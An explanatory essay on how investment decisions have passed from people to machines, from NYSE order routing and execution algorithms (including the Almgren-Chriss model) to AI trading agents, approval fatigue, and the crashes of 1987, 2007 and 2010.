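# How investment decisions pass from people to AI, from order execution to full delegation

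## The decisions involved in managing money, and how they can be handed over

Investment management means deciding what to do with money its owner does not need to spend yet. It covers all the decisions that turn a loose wish, such as having enough to retire on, into an order to buy a certain number of shares at a certain price. For most of its history, people made these decisions themselves or paid other people to make them. Since the 1970s, computers have taken over more and more of the work, starting with delivering orders to the exchange. By 2026, some brokerages let customers connect an AI agent (a language model with tools such as market data and order entry) to an account holding real money.

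"A computer manages my savings" can therefore mean very different things. The computer may pick the investments or only place the orders, and it may need approval for every purchase or for none.

### The decision chain

A saver with $100,000 that she will not need for fifteen years has to make a sequence of choices, called the decision chain, which begins with a goal and some limits. She wants her money to grow faster than prices, and she does not want the balance to fall more than 25% below its highest point. She also rules out leverage, which means investing borrowed money along with one's own. Leverage makes both gains and losses larger relative to the investor's own money. If she borrowed $50,000 and invested it with her savings, a 20% fall in her investments would cost her $30,000, or 30% of her savings. Together the goal and the limits form a mandate, within which a manager, human or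 machine, may choose investments freely.

Next, she decides how to split the money between asset classes, which are broad families of investment such as shares, bonds and cash. She considers 60% shares and 40% bonds. Many professionals use that mix as a benchmark, a standard portfolio or index that investors compare their own results with. She also looks at the mix's volatility, the typical size of the swings in a portfolio's returns around their average, usually stated per year. If the mix earns 6% a year on average with a volatility of 10%, its return should fall between a 4% loss and a 16% gain in roughly two years out of three.

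Her 25% limit on losses is too tight for a 60/40 mix. In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) simulated that mix from 1996 to 2026 and found a worst fall of 34.3%, which would take $100,000 down to $65,700. She must either hold fewer shares or accept a deeper possible loss. Suppose she raises the limit to 35% and keeps the mix. This is a small revision to the mandate, but who gets to make it will be important below.

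She has already begun on research, which in practice informs several decisions in the chain. A common tool is the backtest, which calculates how a strategy would have performed in the past. Professional research is slow. Ang and colleagues, who run a firm that builds AI systems for investors, estimate that forecasting returns takes hours per asset class and that one analyst can follow 10 to 20 companies in depth.

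Then she has to choose particular investments and how much of each to buy. She could put the $60,000 for shares into an index fund, which holds the shares on a published list, usually in proportion to each company's market value. Or she could put $3,000 into each of twenty companies. Picking companies makes financial sense only if she expects alpha, which is the part of a return that isn't explained by the benchmark's return or by extra risk. If the benchmark earns 7% and her twenty companies earn 8% at the same risk, her alpha is one percentage point, or $600.

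Execution turns the decision into orders in the market. For her it is nearly trivial, because if she pays ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) too much, she loses $60. A pension fund buying a thousand times as much can push up the price it pays, so execution became a specialist's job long before it was automated.

The last steps are monitoring and exit. If after a year the shares have grown to $72,000 while the bonds are still worth $40,000, shares make up 64% of the total, and she must move $4,800 from shares into bonds to get back to 60%. She could also leave the holdings as they are, or decide that her reasons for owning shares no longer hold and sell them all.

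Large institutions follow much the same steps, with more documentation. Ang and colleagues describe a cycle, typically repeated quarterly or twice a year, that starts with an investment policy statement (the written mandate) and moves through forecasts for each asset class, target weights, trading, and monitoring.

### Which links, and how much approval

Which links in this chain a machine handles and how much approval it needs are separate questions, and engineers learned some time ago to distinguish them. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), graded scales of automation go back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) then sorted a system's functions into four types, from gathering information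 to carrying out an action, and let designers set the level of automation for each type separately.

Five degrees of approval are enough for money, and the saver's $4,800 illustrates them. With information only, the machine reports that shares have drifted to 64%, and she does the rest. Under trade-by-trade approval, it drafts the order to sell and waits for her yes. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, includes the same arrangement in its own scale, where the computer executes its recommendation "when and if the human approves". A standing rule is an instruction she writes once, such as "whenever shares pass 63%, sell back to 60%", which the machine carries out without asking her and with no discretion. Under a mandate, she states her goal and her 35% limit, and the machine decides whether to sell, what to sell and what to buy instead. Under full delegation, her only role is to own the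 money, and the machine may also raise the limit to 45% if it judges 35% too cautious.

A single product can span most of this range. *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US online brokerage Robinhood, suggests requests a customer might make of a connected agent. One is to explain the risks in a portfolio, which is information only. Another is to buy $100 of a certain stock every time it falls 2% or more in a day, which is a standing rule. A third is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which amounts to a loose mandate if the customer has also waived confirmation.

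Published scales for AI agents mostly stop short of full delegation, even where their top level sounds like it. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, or *SoK* (2026), calls an agent "fully autonomous" when it manages a portfolio without human oversight of individual transactions, but people still set the goals and constraints, so the agent works under a mandate. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but the agent is still carrying out a request that somebody made and cannot replace it with another.

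The system that Ang and colleagues built stops short of full delegation. Its 44 agents forecast returns, construct competing portfolios, criticise and vote on them, and combine them into a recommendation, all under a policy statement that people wrote. The agents must keep to a list of 18 asset classes and hold the portfolio's tracking error, a measure of how far its returns stray from the benchmark's, to no more than 6%. The statement also sets a softer target of volatility between 8% and 12%. In a trial run in March 2026, the agents settled on 7.54% and flagged the miss for the investment committee. One further agent compares old forecasts with what happened and rewrites the other agents' instructions and code. It needs a person's consent for larger rewrites and cannot change the policy statement. The arrangement would become full delegation if this agent could also rewrite the policy statement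 and its changes took effect without a committee's approval.

Ang and colleagues also point out that an institution can change the degree of autonomy without changing the software, by loosening or tightening the limits. Mandates can therefore differ widely in how much freedom they give the machine. One that permits only a very small tracking error gives it little more freedom than a standing rule would.

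The table places some familiar arrangements on both scales.

| Arrangement | Links the machine handles | Degree of approval | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | Selection and sizing within one asset class | Standing rule | The rules of the index; whether to buy the fund |
| Robo-adviser (an online service that assigns a portfolio from a questionnaire) | Split between asset classes, rebalancing, routine orders | Standing rule | The model portfolios; the client's answers |
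| Execution algorithm | Execution | Mandate, over that link alone | What to trade, how much and by when |
| AI agent in a brokerage account, approvals on | Research, selection and sizing, placing the order | Trade-by-trade approval | The goal; every order |
| The same agent, approvals off | The same links, and monitoring if asked | Standing rule or mandate, depending on the request | The goal; how much money to put in the account |
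| The system of Ang and colleagues | Forecasts, split between asset classes, choice of method | Mandate, with a committee reviewing the result | The policy statement |

In two of these rows, the wording of the arrangement doesn't match how much the software decides. A robo-adviser's client usually grants broad legal discretion, but the software uses very little of it because it follows rules written by the firm's staff. With the AI agent, the wording understates the software's role. Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours", but warns on the same page that an agent may trade without their input on each transaction. The first statement settles who bears the loss, but it can be plainly false as a description of who chose the shares.

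### Narrow tasks first

Machines began carrying out trades before they were trusted to give advice, so the history does not fit a single ladder of automation on which they first advise and later earn enough trust to act. Execution algorithms were splitting large orders into small ones and timing each trade, without anyone approving them one by one, years before people would have let a computer propose how to divide a family's savings. Language models can now draft an entire portfolio and explain it, but they often need approval before buying any of it. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports that most portfolio decisions still require explicit human approval, so agents work mainly as co-pilots.

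Feng and colleagues partly explain this by treating autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A fairly weak agent can run unsupervised on a simple, well-defined task, and a strong one can consult its user before every step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction for companies, and ties the permitted level of autonomy to how much accountability a company is willing to take on.

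Permission is easier to give when mistakes are small and show up quickly. A trading desk can compare an algorithm's prices with the day's average that same evening, and a bad result usually costs a few basis points. A poor split between shares and bonds may not become apparent for a decade, and even then it is hard to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck. Ang and colleagues concede that it will take some time to tell whether their system's self-rewriting improves results. They cannot rely on a clean backtest either, because a language model has learned from text that records how past markets turned out, and a test on those years would partly measure its memory.

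### Delegation and displacement

A person who delegates a decision can take it back. In displacement, she no longer makes the decision or is no longer able to. The two can look identical day to day, because the machine does the work in both.

As documented, the brokerage agents of 2026 are clear cases of delegation. At launch, Robinhood (2026) confined the agent to a separate account holding only what the customer deposits there, and let the customer disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for viewing a portfolio, fetching quotes, and simulating, placing and cancelling orders, but none for setting the goal, which has to come from the customer.

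But a right to take a decision back is only as useful as the person's ability to exercise it. Suppose our saver lets an agent run her $60,000 of shares for five years and then disconnects it. The orders stop, but she is left with, say, forty holdings she did not choose, bought for reasons she never read. If she has stopped following markets, her realistic options are to sell everything or reconnect the agent. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and they counted complacency and the decay of skills among the drawbacks a designer should weigh.

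Displacement is sometimes harmless. Hardly anyone today could carry out an order on a crowded exchange floor, and savers are no worse off for it. Displacement becomes serious towards the top of the chain, where people decide what the money is for. The gradual disempowerment argument is about this kind of displacement. It holds that people could lose their influence over the economy through many handovers that are each sensible on their own.

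### When approval becomes nominal

Trade-by-trade approval is a safeguard against all this only if the owner has time to review each trade. An agent that makes a decision every five minutes in a market that never closes, such as cryptocurrency, makes 288 a day. Spending one minute on each would take the owner 4.8 hours every day. If she has only half an hour, each decision gets about six seconds, enough to read the name of the asset and the amount but not much else. The agent still cannot trade without her approval, but in practice she has given it a mandate.

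Robinhood's product page *Put institutional power to work* says that trade approvals are on by default and lists agents that research and trade continuously as "coming soon". Continuous trading would be difficult if a person had to approve each trade.

The best measurements of human attention under such a load come from programming, where AI agents ask permission before running commands on a user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "approval fatigue" for the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of single requests. That rate alone is little evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless. So the company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, partway through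 each, swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

At one decision every five minutes, our saver would reach her fiftieth request in a little over four hours. She might do better than the testers, who worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic also had a reason to make human review look bad, because it published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. Still, the set-up alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 17% to 5%, because the early and late requests came in the same kind of session.

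More encouragingly, the same data show that users reject 39% of plans when the coding agent asks them to approve a plan instead of a single command. People seem to review carefully when they have few things to review and each one matters. This is a reason for investors to move approval from individual orders to the split between asset classes or the mandate itself. A committee can still approve things at those levels without proper scrutiny, and Ang and colleagues suggest making its members record a response to every limit that the machine has missed.

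Experienced users of coding agents seem to be moving away from step-by-step approval on their own. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let its coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, they give it more freedom as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems off. This kind of supervision would work only partly for trading, because an investor who notices a bad purchase after the order has gone through can only sell at the current price, while a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file.

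## Computers take over order execution, 1970s to 2000s

Until the 1970s, people carried orders by hand across the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). A brokerage phoned or teleprinted an order to a booth at the edge of the trading floor, and a floor broker took it to the post where that stock traded. There he dealt either with another broker or with the specialist, the dealer responsible for orderly trading in the stock, who kept a book of waiting orders and traded with his own money when nobody else would. News of the price then went back by the same route. Computers first took over carrying these messages, and only much later began to handle the trading itself.

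### Electronic order routing

In 1966 the New York Stock Exchange began moving orders onto computers, starting with odd lots, which are orders for fewer than 100 shares. Few members cared about these orders, and Keith and Grody write in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* that automating them posed no real threat to the members' main business. Bolder plans in the early 1970s all failed. One, called CENTAUR, would have had floor brokers carry terminals and strap the batteries to their belts. Around that time, the head broker of a large firm discovered that someone had cross-hatched parts of his order forms to help the typists. He tore up the forms in the middle of the floor and refused to trade until he got the old ones back.

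The system that succeeded was Designated Order Turnaround (DOT), which its designers planned in about an afternoon. It sent each order electronically to the specialist's post, where a printer produced a card much like the old ticket. The specialist traded as before and marked the card, and a computer supplied the rest of the report. DOT was useful even to a single specialist, while CENTAUR would have been useful only after most of the floor had adopted it.

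Hasbrouck, Sofianos and Sosebee (1993), in *New York Stock Exchange Systems and Trading Procedures*, date the DOT pilot to 1 March 1976. At first it took market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price, for fewer than 200 shares. It also took limit orders, which trade only at a stated price or better, for up to 100 shares. By 1993 the exchange had raised the maximums to 30,099 shares for market orders and 99,999 for limit orders. In 1992 the upgraded system, SuperDot, delivered about 75% of orders to the specialists but accounted for only 28% of the shares traded, because brokers still carried large and awkward orders by hand.

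A person still had to execute nearly every order that arrived electronically. The specialist saw it on a screen and chose whether to match it with a waiting order, offer it to nearby brokers or trade against it himself, which took 28 seconds on average. The exchange's leaders wanted people to keep making these decisions. In 1980 its chairman, Mil Batten, said its technology respected "the crucial importance of human judgment in making execution decisions", according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*.

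### Program trading and index funds

Electronic routing made it practical to trade a long list of shares at once. The NYSE called this program trading, and applied the term when someone traded 15 or more stocks together as one basket worth at least $1 million. The definition depends on the number of stocks and their total value, so a person may well have chosen every stock in the basket. Many people blamed program trading for the crash of October 1987.

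The growth of program trading is easy to overstate. *Program trading averaged 53.3 percent of NYSE volume during June 6-10* (Mondo Visione, 2005) adds the shares that programs bought to the shares they sold, then divides by a volume that counts each traded share only once. Programs accounted for 26.7% of all shares bought and sold that week. On the same basis, their share was between 17% and 18% in a week of 2002 (Mondo Visione, *Program trading averaged 34.9 percent of NYSE volume during Dec. 9-Dec. 13*, 2002) and 34.1% in a week of 2012 (NYSE, *Program Trading Purchases and Sales*, 2012). Single weeks are weak evidence of a trend, but these suggest that the share roughly doubled in ten years.

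Index funds are well suited to program trading because they have to own everything on their list. The US fund company Vanguard opened the first one for the general public in 1976, the same year as the DOT pilot. In an index fund, a published rule replaces the person who picks the shares. Suppose an index contains three companies with market values of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. If savers put $10 million into the fund, it buys $6 million, $3 million and $1 million of the three. If the first company's share price then doubles, that company makes up 75% of both the index and the fund, without the fund making any trades. The fund has to trade only when savers add or withdraw money, or when the index itself changes.

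Index fund investors handed over the choice of stocks, a decision high up the chain, at about the time the exchange was automating the delivery of small orders. They could do this early because tracking an index required no judgement by a machine. A clerk with a calculator could have done the calculations, and anyone could check the fund's holdings against the index. People still exercised some judgement in maintaining the index. For example, a committee decides which companies belong in the S&P 500.

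### Splitting a large order

Large orders had to be managed as well as delivered. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) gives the example of a pension fund manager who wants to buy 30,000 shares of IBM. She could once have hired a dealer to find someone willing to sell the whole block, or a floor broker to stand at the IBM post and buy a little at a time through the day to avoid driving up the price. As trading became electronic, a program could do the floor broker's job more cheaply, and by 2008 almost every large brokerage offered such programs to its institutional clients.

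The simplest execution programs split an order evenly over time. To sell 120,000 shares in six hours, such a program sells 20,000 an hour. But trading is usually heavier near the opening and the close, so selling 20,000 shares may have little effect on the price at ten in the morning but push it down at one in the afternoon. A second kind of program therefore sells in proportion to the stock's usual trading volume at each time of day. If a quarter of the day's trading normally takes place in the first hour, the program sells 30,000 of the 120,000 shares in that hour and fewer around midday.

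A second kind of program aims for the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which is the total money spent on a stock during the day divided by the number of shares traded. If 100,000 shares change hands at $50.00 and 300,000 at $50.40, the VWAP is $50.30. A fund that bought at $50.33 paid three cents a share, or about six basis points, more than the average buyer. Trading in a regular pattern is risky because other traders who notice a sale every ten minutes, for example, can lower their bids just before the next one. Some algorithms therefore randomly vary the size of the pieces of an order.

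### The Almgren-Chriss model

A fund that spreads its order by time or volume must still decide how quickly to trade. Selling fast drives down the price it receives, but if it sells slowly, the market may fall while it still holds most of the shares. In *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, Almgren and Chriss (1999) worked out the best compromise between the two.

Suppose a fund must sell X shares by a deadline T, and let x(t) be the number still unsold at time t. In the model, the price fluctuates at random with volatility σ, whatever the fund does, and each share sold lowers it permanently by a small amount γ. Selling also has a temporary impact that affects only the shares being sold at that moment. This impact is the sum of a fixed amount ε (roughly half the gap between buying and selling prices, plus fees) and η times the speed of selling.

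The cost of the whole operation is the value of the shares at the starting price minus the money the fund receives. Nobody knows this cost in advance, but the model gives its expected value E and its variance V. When the trades are small and close together, the formulas are:

E = ½γX² + εX + η ∫ v(t)² dt

V = σ² ∫ x(t)² dt

Here v(t) is the speed of selling, and both integrals run from 0 to T. The first two terms of E are the same for every schedule that only sells, so only the third depends on pace. The third term contains the square of the speed, so selling twice as fast for half the time doubles it. The variance depends on how many shares the fund still holds and for how long.

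The fund then chooses the schedule that minimises

E + λV

where λ is its risk aversion, the extra expected cost it will accept to remove one unit of variance. At the minimum, the curve of unsold shares has to satisfy the equation x″ = k²x, with k = √(λσ²/η). In words, the rate of selling slows down in proportion to the number of shares left. Since the fund starts with X shares and must end with none, the only solution is

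x(t)/X = sinh(k(T − t)) / sinh(kT)

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2. The number k measures urgency. It rises with volatility and with the fund's risk aversion, and falls when quick selling is expensive. With no deadline at all, the fund would reduce its holding to about 37% of the original in a time of 1/k. Almgren and Chriss call that time the trade's "half-life", while admitting that the name is loose.

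When kT = 2, the unsold share halfway through the selling period is sinh(1)/sinh(2), or 1.175/3.627, which is 32%. The fund has therefore sold 68% of its shares, compared with 50% on an even schedule. The table adds a less urgent case and shows the costs of both relative to the even schedule. The cost column includes only the part of expected cost that depends on the pace of selling.

| Schedule | Sold after a quarter of the time | Sold after half | Sold after three quarters | Pace-dependent cost | Variance of cost |
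|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (λ = 0) | 25% | 50% | 75% | baseline | baseline |
| kT = 1 | 30% | 56% | 79% | 2% higher | 12% lower |
| kT = 2 | 41% | 68% | 86% | 19% higher | 34% lower |

The first reduction in risk adds little cost. Moving from the even schedule to kT = 1 cuts variance by 12% and raises cost by 2%, while going on to kT = 2 cuts variance by another 22 percentage points but raises cost by another 17. Almgren and Chriss show that small departures from the even schedule generally reduce risk at little extra cost. They call the even schedule "naïve" because it makes sense only for a fund that doesn't mind risk.

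The model gives a fund with ten million shares to sell the same curve as a fund with ten thousand, because cost and variance both grow with the square of the order. Almgren and Chriss suggest using a higher η for large orders. The model also assumes that past price changes don't help predict future ones, so a fund that recalculated its schedule at midday would get the rest of the morning's plan again, however far the price had moved. Unexpected news can make that plan wrong, and Almgren and Chriss advise traders to watch the market and react quickly when it does. Commercial algorithms do much of this monitoring and adjust their orders as conditions change.

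People still supplied the order, the deadline and λ, the measure of risk aversion. Analysts can estimate volatility and market impact from past trades, but they can't determine from market data how much risk a fund should tolerate, a judgement Almgren and Chriss call "partly subjective".

### Effects on the cost of trading

Algorithms could make trading cheaper or more expensive for everyone else. If they are good at posting offers to buy and sell, competition should narrow the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. If they are mainly good at finding and accepting other people's outdated offers, traders who post offers will want a wider spread as protection. Algorithmic trading and market liquidity (the ease of trading quickly without moving the price) both grew for years, but that alone could not show that one caused the other.

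Hendershott and colleagues used a change of procedure at the NYSE to separate cause from coincidence. Floor clerks had been typing in each stock's best prices and could barely keep up. In 2003 the exchange began using software to publish a new quote whenever the order book changed, which gave algorithms much faster information. It switched over six large, active stocks on 29 January, more than 200 others during the next two months, and all the rest on 27 May. Between the first and last of those dates, the researchers could compare stocks that had automatic quotes with stocks that did not yet have them, so market-wide rises or falls could not distort the result. They followed 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003.

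Researchers could not see which orders came from algorithms, so they counted electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) relative to the value of trading. In the most active fifth of stocks, message traffic rose by about 50% as automatic quotes were introduced. Faster typing by human traders is unlikely to explain that increase.

The quoted half-spread is the distance from the best price to the midpoint between buying and selling prices. For the largest fifth of companies, it narrowed by 0.50 basis points, compared with an average of about 5.3 across the earlier and later years combined. The effective half-spread, which uses the prices investors paid, narrowed by 0.17 basis points, or $17 on a trade of $1 million. Posted offers covered somewhat fewer shares, but the researchers calculated that even a large trader was better off overall. They found no reliable effect for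 small companies, possibly because most of them switched on the same final day, leaving little to compare.

Hendershott and colleagues had expected algorithms to compete away the profits of whoever posted the offers, but those profits per trade went up. The savings came from smaller losses to better-informed traders, because an algorithm can cancel an outdated offer before anyone takes it. Specialists took part in less of the trading in large stocks, so other firms probably collected the extra profit. The researchers suggest that the best algorithms faced little competition at first because rivals needed time to build their own.

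The effective spread narrowed, and the researchers argue that automatic quotes alone are unlikely to explain this, because fresher quotes would almost certainly have made the spread look wider. In the abstract of the published article, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), they still conclude that algorithmic trading improved liquidity, particularly for large stocks. The evidence is convincing for those stocks in 2003, when the market was rising, but it doesn't show how algorithms behave in a panic. In the crash of May 2010, many of them stopped trading.

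### Floor brokers, specialists and desk traders

The people who had executed orders by hand lost most of that work. By the time of the 2003 experiment, floor brokers were already handling less business, and small orders could execute automatically. Specialists lost most of their manual work when the NYSE introduced its Hybrid Market in 2006. In a Federal Register filing (2008), the exchange said its systems had taken over the matching and execution of electronic orders, and proposed replacing specialists with a new kind of dealer, the designated market maker.

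Banks' trading desks shrank as well. In 2000 Goldman Sachs employed about 600 people in New York to trade US shares for its large clients. MIT Technology Review reported in 2017 that two of those traders were left, and that some 200 computer engineers supported the programs that did the rest of the trading. The bank needed fewer skilled staff, and traders with long experience of judging markets could not easily become engineers.

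Algorithms' share of trading volume in the United States grew from almost nothing in the late 1990s to about a third by 2007, according to an estimate cited by Hendershott and colleagues. In the cash market of India's National Stock Exchange, it rose from 17% in fiscal 2011 to 50% in fiscal 2025. These percentages are a poor measure of who makes investment decisions, because if a manager decides to sell a million shares and gives the order to an algorithm, the whole sale counts as algorithmic trading.

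### Why execution went first

Execution is an unusually narrow task. The program receives an order and a deadline, and has to get a good price. It needs no information about why the fund is selling or what the money is for, and a person can settle even the difficult question of how much risk to take by setting a single number.

A trading desk gets quick feedback on each trade, and it also sends so many orders that it can soon tell whether a new algorithm is better. Suppose the algorithm saves an average of five basis points per order, while luck moves the cost of any one order by about 50 basis points in either direction. The desk would need around 400 orders to be reasonably sure of the improvement, which a busy desk can collect in weeks. If a new way of dividing money between shares and bonds earns one percentage point a year more than the old one, and luck moves the difference by five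 points in a typical year, it would take about 100 years to be equally sure.

Mistakes are also usually easy to correct. A trader who dislikes how an algorithm is trading can stop it and execute the rest of the order herself. The shares already sold may have fetched a poor price, but the fund ends up with the holdings its manager wanted. This remedy fails when many algorithms sell at the same time, because stopping one of them has little effect on the price.

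Brokers and specialists owned and governed the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which helps explain why it took so long to automate execution. They accepted electronic routing fairly early because it helped them handle more business, but they earned their living by executing orders. In 1978 a new electronic network linked the NYSE with the regional exchanges, but it only carried orders, and a specialist still had to execute them from paper. Bill Lupien, a Pacific exchange official who had proposed such a link, later told the SEC Historical Society there was "no question we could have done it automated", and that the NYSE hadn't wanted to.

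## Crashes and errors in automated trading, 1987 to 2012

In four well-known cases between 1987 and 2012, either stopping a single trading program would not have prevented the damage, or nobody stopped it in time. In October 1987 and August 2007, many investors following similar rules tried to exit similar holdings at once. In May 2010, a fund used a common kind of selling rule on an afternoon when few traders wanted to buy. In August 2012, a broker had faulty software and no working way to halt it.

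### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a standing rule meant to let pension funds profit from a rising market while limiting their losses in a falling one. A provider's computer model calculated how much of the portfolio should be in shares at each level of the market. The fund sold shares when prices fell and bought them when prices rose, which is the opposite of rebalancing to a fixed split between shares and other assets.

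Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $80 million. The amount above $80 million is its cushion. Under a simplified version of the rule, the fund holds three times its cushion in shares, so it starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If shares fall 10%, the fund is worth $94 million and its cushion is $14 million. The rule now allows only $42 million in shares, so the fund must sell $12 million of its remaining $54 million. After another 10% fall, it must sell a further $8.4 million. The $80 million is safe as long as the fund can always sell again before prices drop by a third from their level at its last sale.

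The real models were more complicated but required sales on a similar scale. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), in the official account known as the Brady report, found that a typical model required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall. Most providers sold index futures instead of shares. These are contracts whose value follows a share index, so selling them reduces a fund's exposure to the whole market in one trade. The selling spread from futures to shares through index arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between the two markets. They bought the cheap futures in Chicago and sold the matching shares in New York, often through the DOT system.

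The first falls had ordinary causes. On Wednesday 14 October, the US government announced a larger trade deficit than expected, and investors learned of a bill to end tax benefits for financing takeovers. On Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $530 million, $965 million and $2.1 billion of shares respectively. Their models covered at least $60 billion of shares, and the market had fallen about 10%. By Friday evening they should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one provider told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

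Other traders knew roughly how the models worked and could sell before the insurers did. Carlson (2007) notes in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that the Wall Street Journal had reported on 12 October that some people feared portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares that day, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Insurers made about 40% of futures sales by traders other than market makers (dealers who continuously offer to buy and sell).

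The Task Force concluded that the insurers' "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" had turned an ordinary decline into a crash, along with selling by a few mutual funds and by traders who anticipated the insurers' sales. The insurers had relied on what it called an "illusion of liquidity". Each could have sold its own holdings easily in a normal market, but there were too few buyers for all of them together. Every fund had set its own limit on losses without anyone deciding how much insured money the market could safely hold. Some pension funds had bought more shares because they thought the insurance would let them sell quickly.

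Regulators disagreed about how much of the fall to blame on portfolio insurance. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, thought it had made selling faster and more concentrated, and had scared off buyers who couldn't tell how much more selling was coming. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which oversees futures, doubted that portfolio insurers and arbitrageurs had driven prices down in a spiral. It thought their trading mostly brought futures and share prices back into line after investors had reassessed what shares were worth. Each agency was less critical of the market it supervised. US shares would probably have dropped sharply anyway, because London had already fallen 10% before New York opened on Monday, partly because a storm had kept the London market closed on Friday. There is stronger evidence that portfolio insurers sped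 up the fall than that they caused most of it.

People did intervene, but their improvised decisions sometimes made matters worse. Early on Monday afternoon, news services reported that the SEC's chairman had mentioned a possible "very temporary" halt in trading. According to Carlson, traders reportedly sold more because they feared being trapped in their positions, and the chairman later said he had been misinterpreted. On Tuesday the New York Stock Exchange barred index arbitrageurs from using DOT. With few of them trading, stock and futures prices diverged. Around noon the Dow was just above 1,700, but futures prices implied a level near 1,400.

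### Similar funds in August 2007

The portfolio insurers marketed their product openly, so other traders could at least estimate how much they would sell. In August 2007, the managers of some systematic hedge funds discovered how similar their funds were only when the funds began losing money at the same time.

Many of these funds were market-neutral. They bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold short those rated as expensive, meaning they borrowed the shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the whole market falls, gains on the short positions should roughly offset losses on the shares the fund owns. The expected profit on each position was small, so funds often used leverage.

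Suppose a fund with $100 million of capital holds $400 million of shares and has sold another $400 million short. A second fund with similar positions has to close them quickly. Its sales lower the prices of the shares both funds own by 2%, and its purchases raise the prices of the shares both have sold short by 2%. The first fund loses $8 million on each side, or 16% of its capital, although the market as a whole may not have moved. Its positions are now 9.5 times its capital instead of 8. To get back to 8, it must close about $128 million of them, which causes losses at a third fund with similar positions.

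Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed this kind of chain reaction in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* to explain the record losses that began on Monday 6 August. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week. They believed that one or more large portfolios had been sold off quickly, probably by a bank's trading desk or a fund with several strategies that had to raise cash or reduce risk. The losses may therefore have begun with a lender's demand or a manager's decision rather than with a model for picking shares.

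In a follow-up study, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to estimate when the selling took place. They found signs of a small sell-off on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. From 8 August, firms that normally took the other side of such trades temporarily withdrew money from the market, which left fewer buyers for anyone still trying to sell.

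The evidence for a forced sale is indirect. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple market-neutral strategy and looked for hours in which it lost money in unusual ways. They call their conclusions conjectures. Still, a forced sale explains why funds run by different firms failed in the same few days, which bad forecasts alone do not. A manager deciding how much to borrow needed to know how many other funds held the same positions, and nobody had that information.

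### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The selling rule at the centre of the 2010 crash belonged to a single investor, the US mutual fund company Waddell & Reed. On 6 May, with markets already nervous about Europe's finances, the company wanted to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. It chose to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, a widely traded type of index future, worth about $4.1 billion in all.

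The standard account is the CFTC and SEC staff report *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The fund began selling at 2:32 p.m. through an execution algorithm set to trade 9% of the previous minute's volume "without regard to price or time". Tying sales to volume is common and works well on most days, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

However, the rule has no fixed speed. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, puts average daily volume over the previous three days at about 2.4 million contracts, or 5,900 a minute during the main session. At that volume, the algorithm would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in around two hours and 20 minutes. Volume on 6 May was so high that the algorithm finished in about 20 minutes.

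Much of that volume came from traders who did not intend to keep what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade, with an identifier for each account, to identify 16 high-frequency traders, whose computers bought and sold all day while holding very little at any moment. These accounts made up 29% of trading on 6 May, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. Both groups added to the volume that set the algorithm's pace, but they could absorb only a small part of the order.

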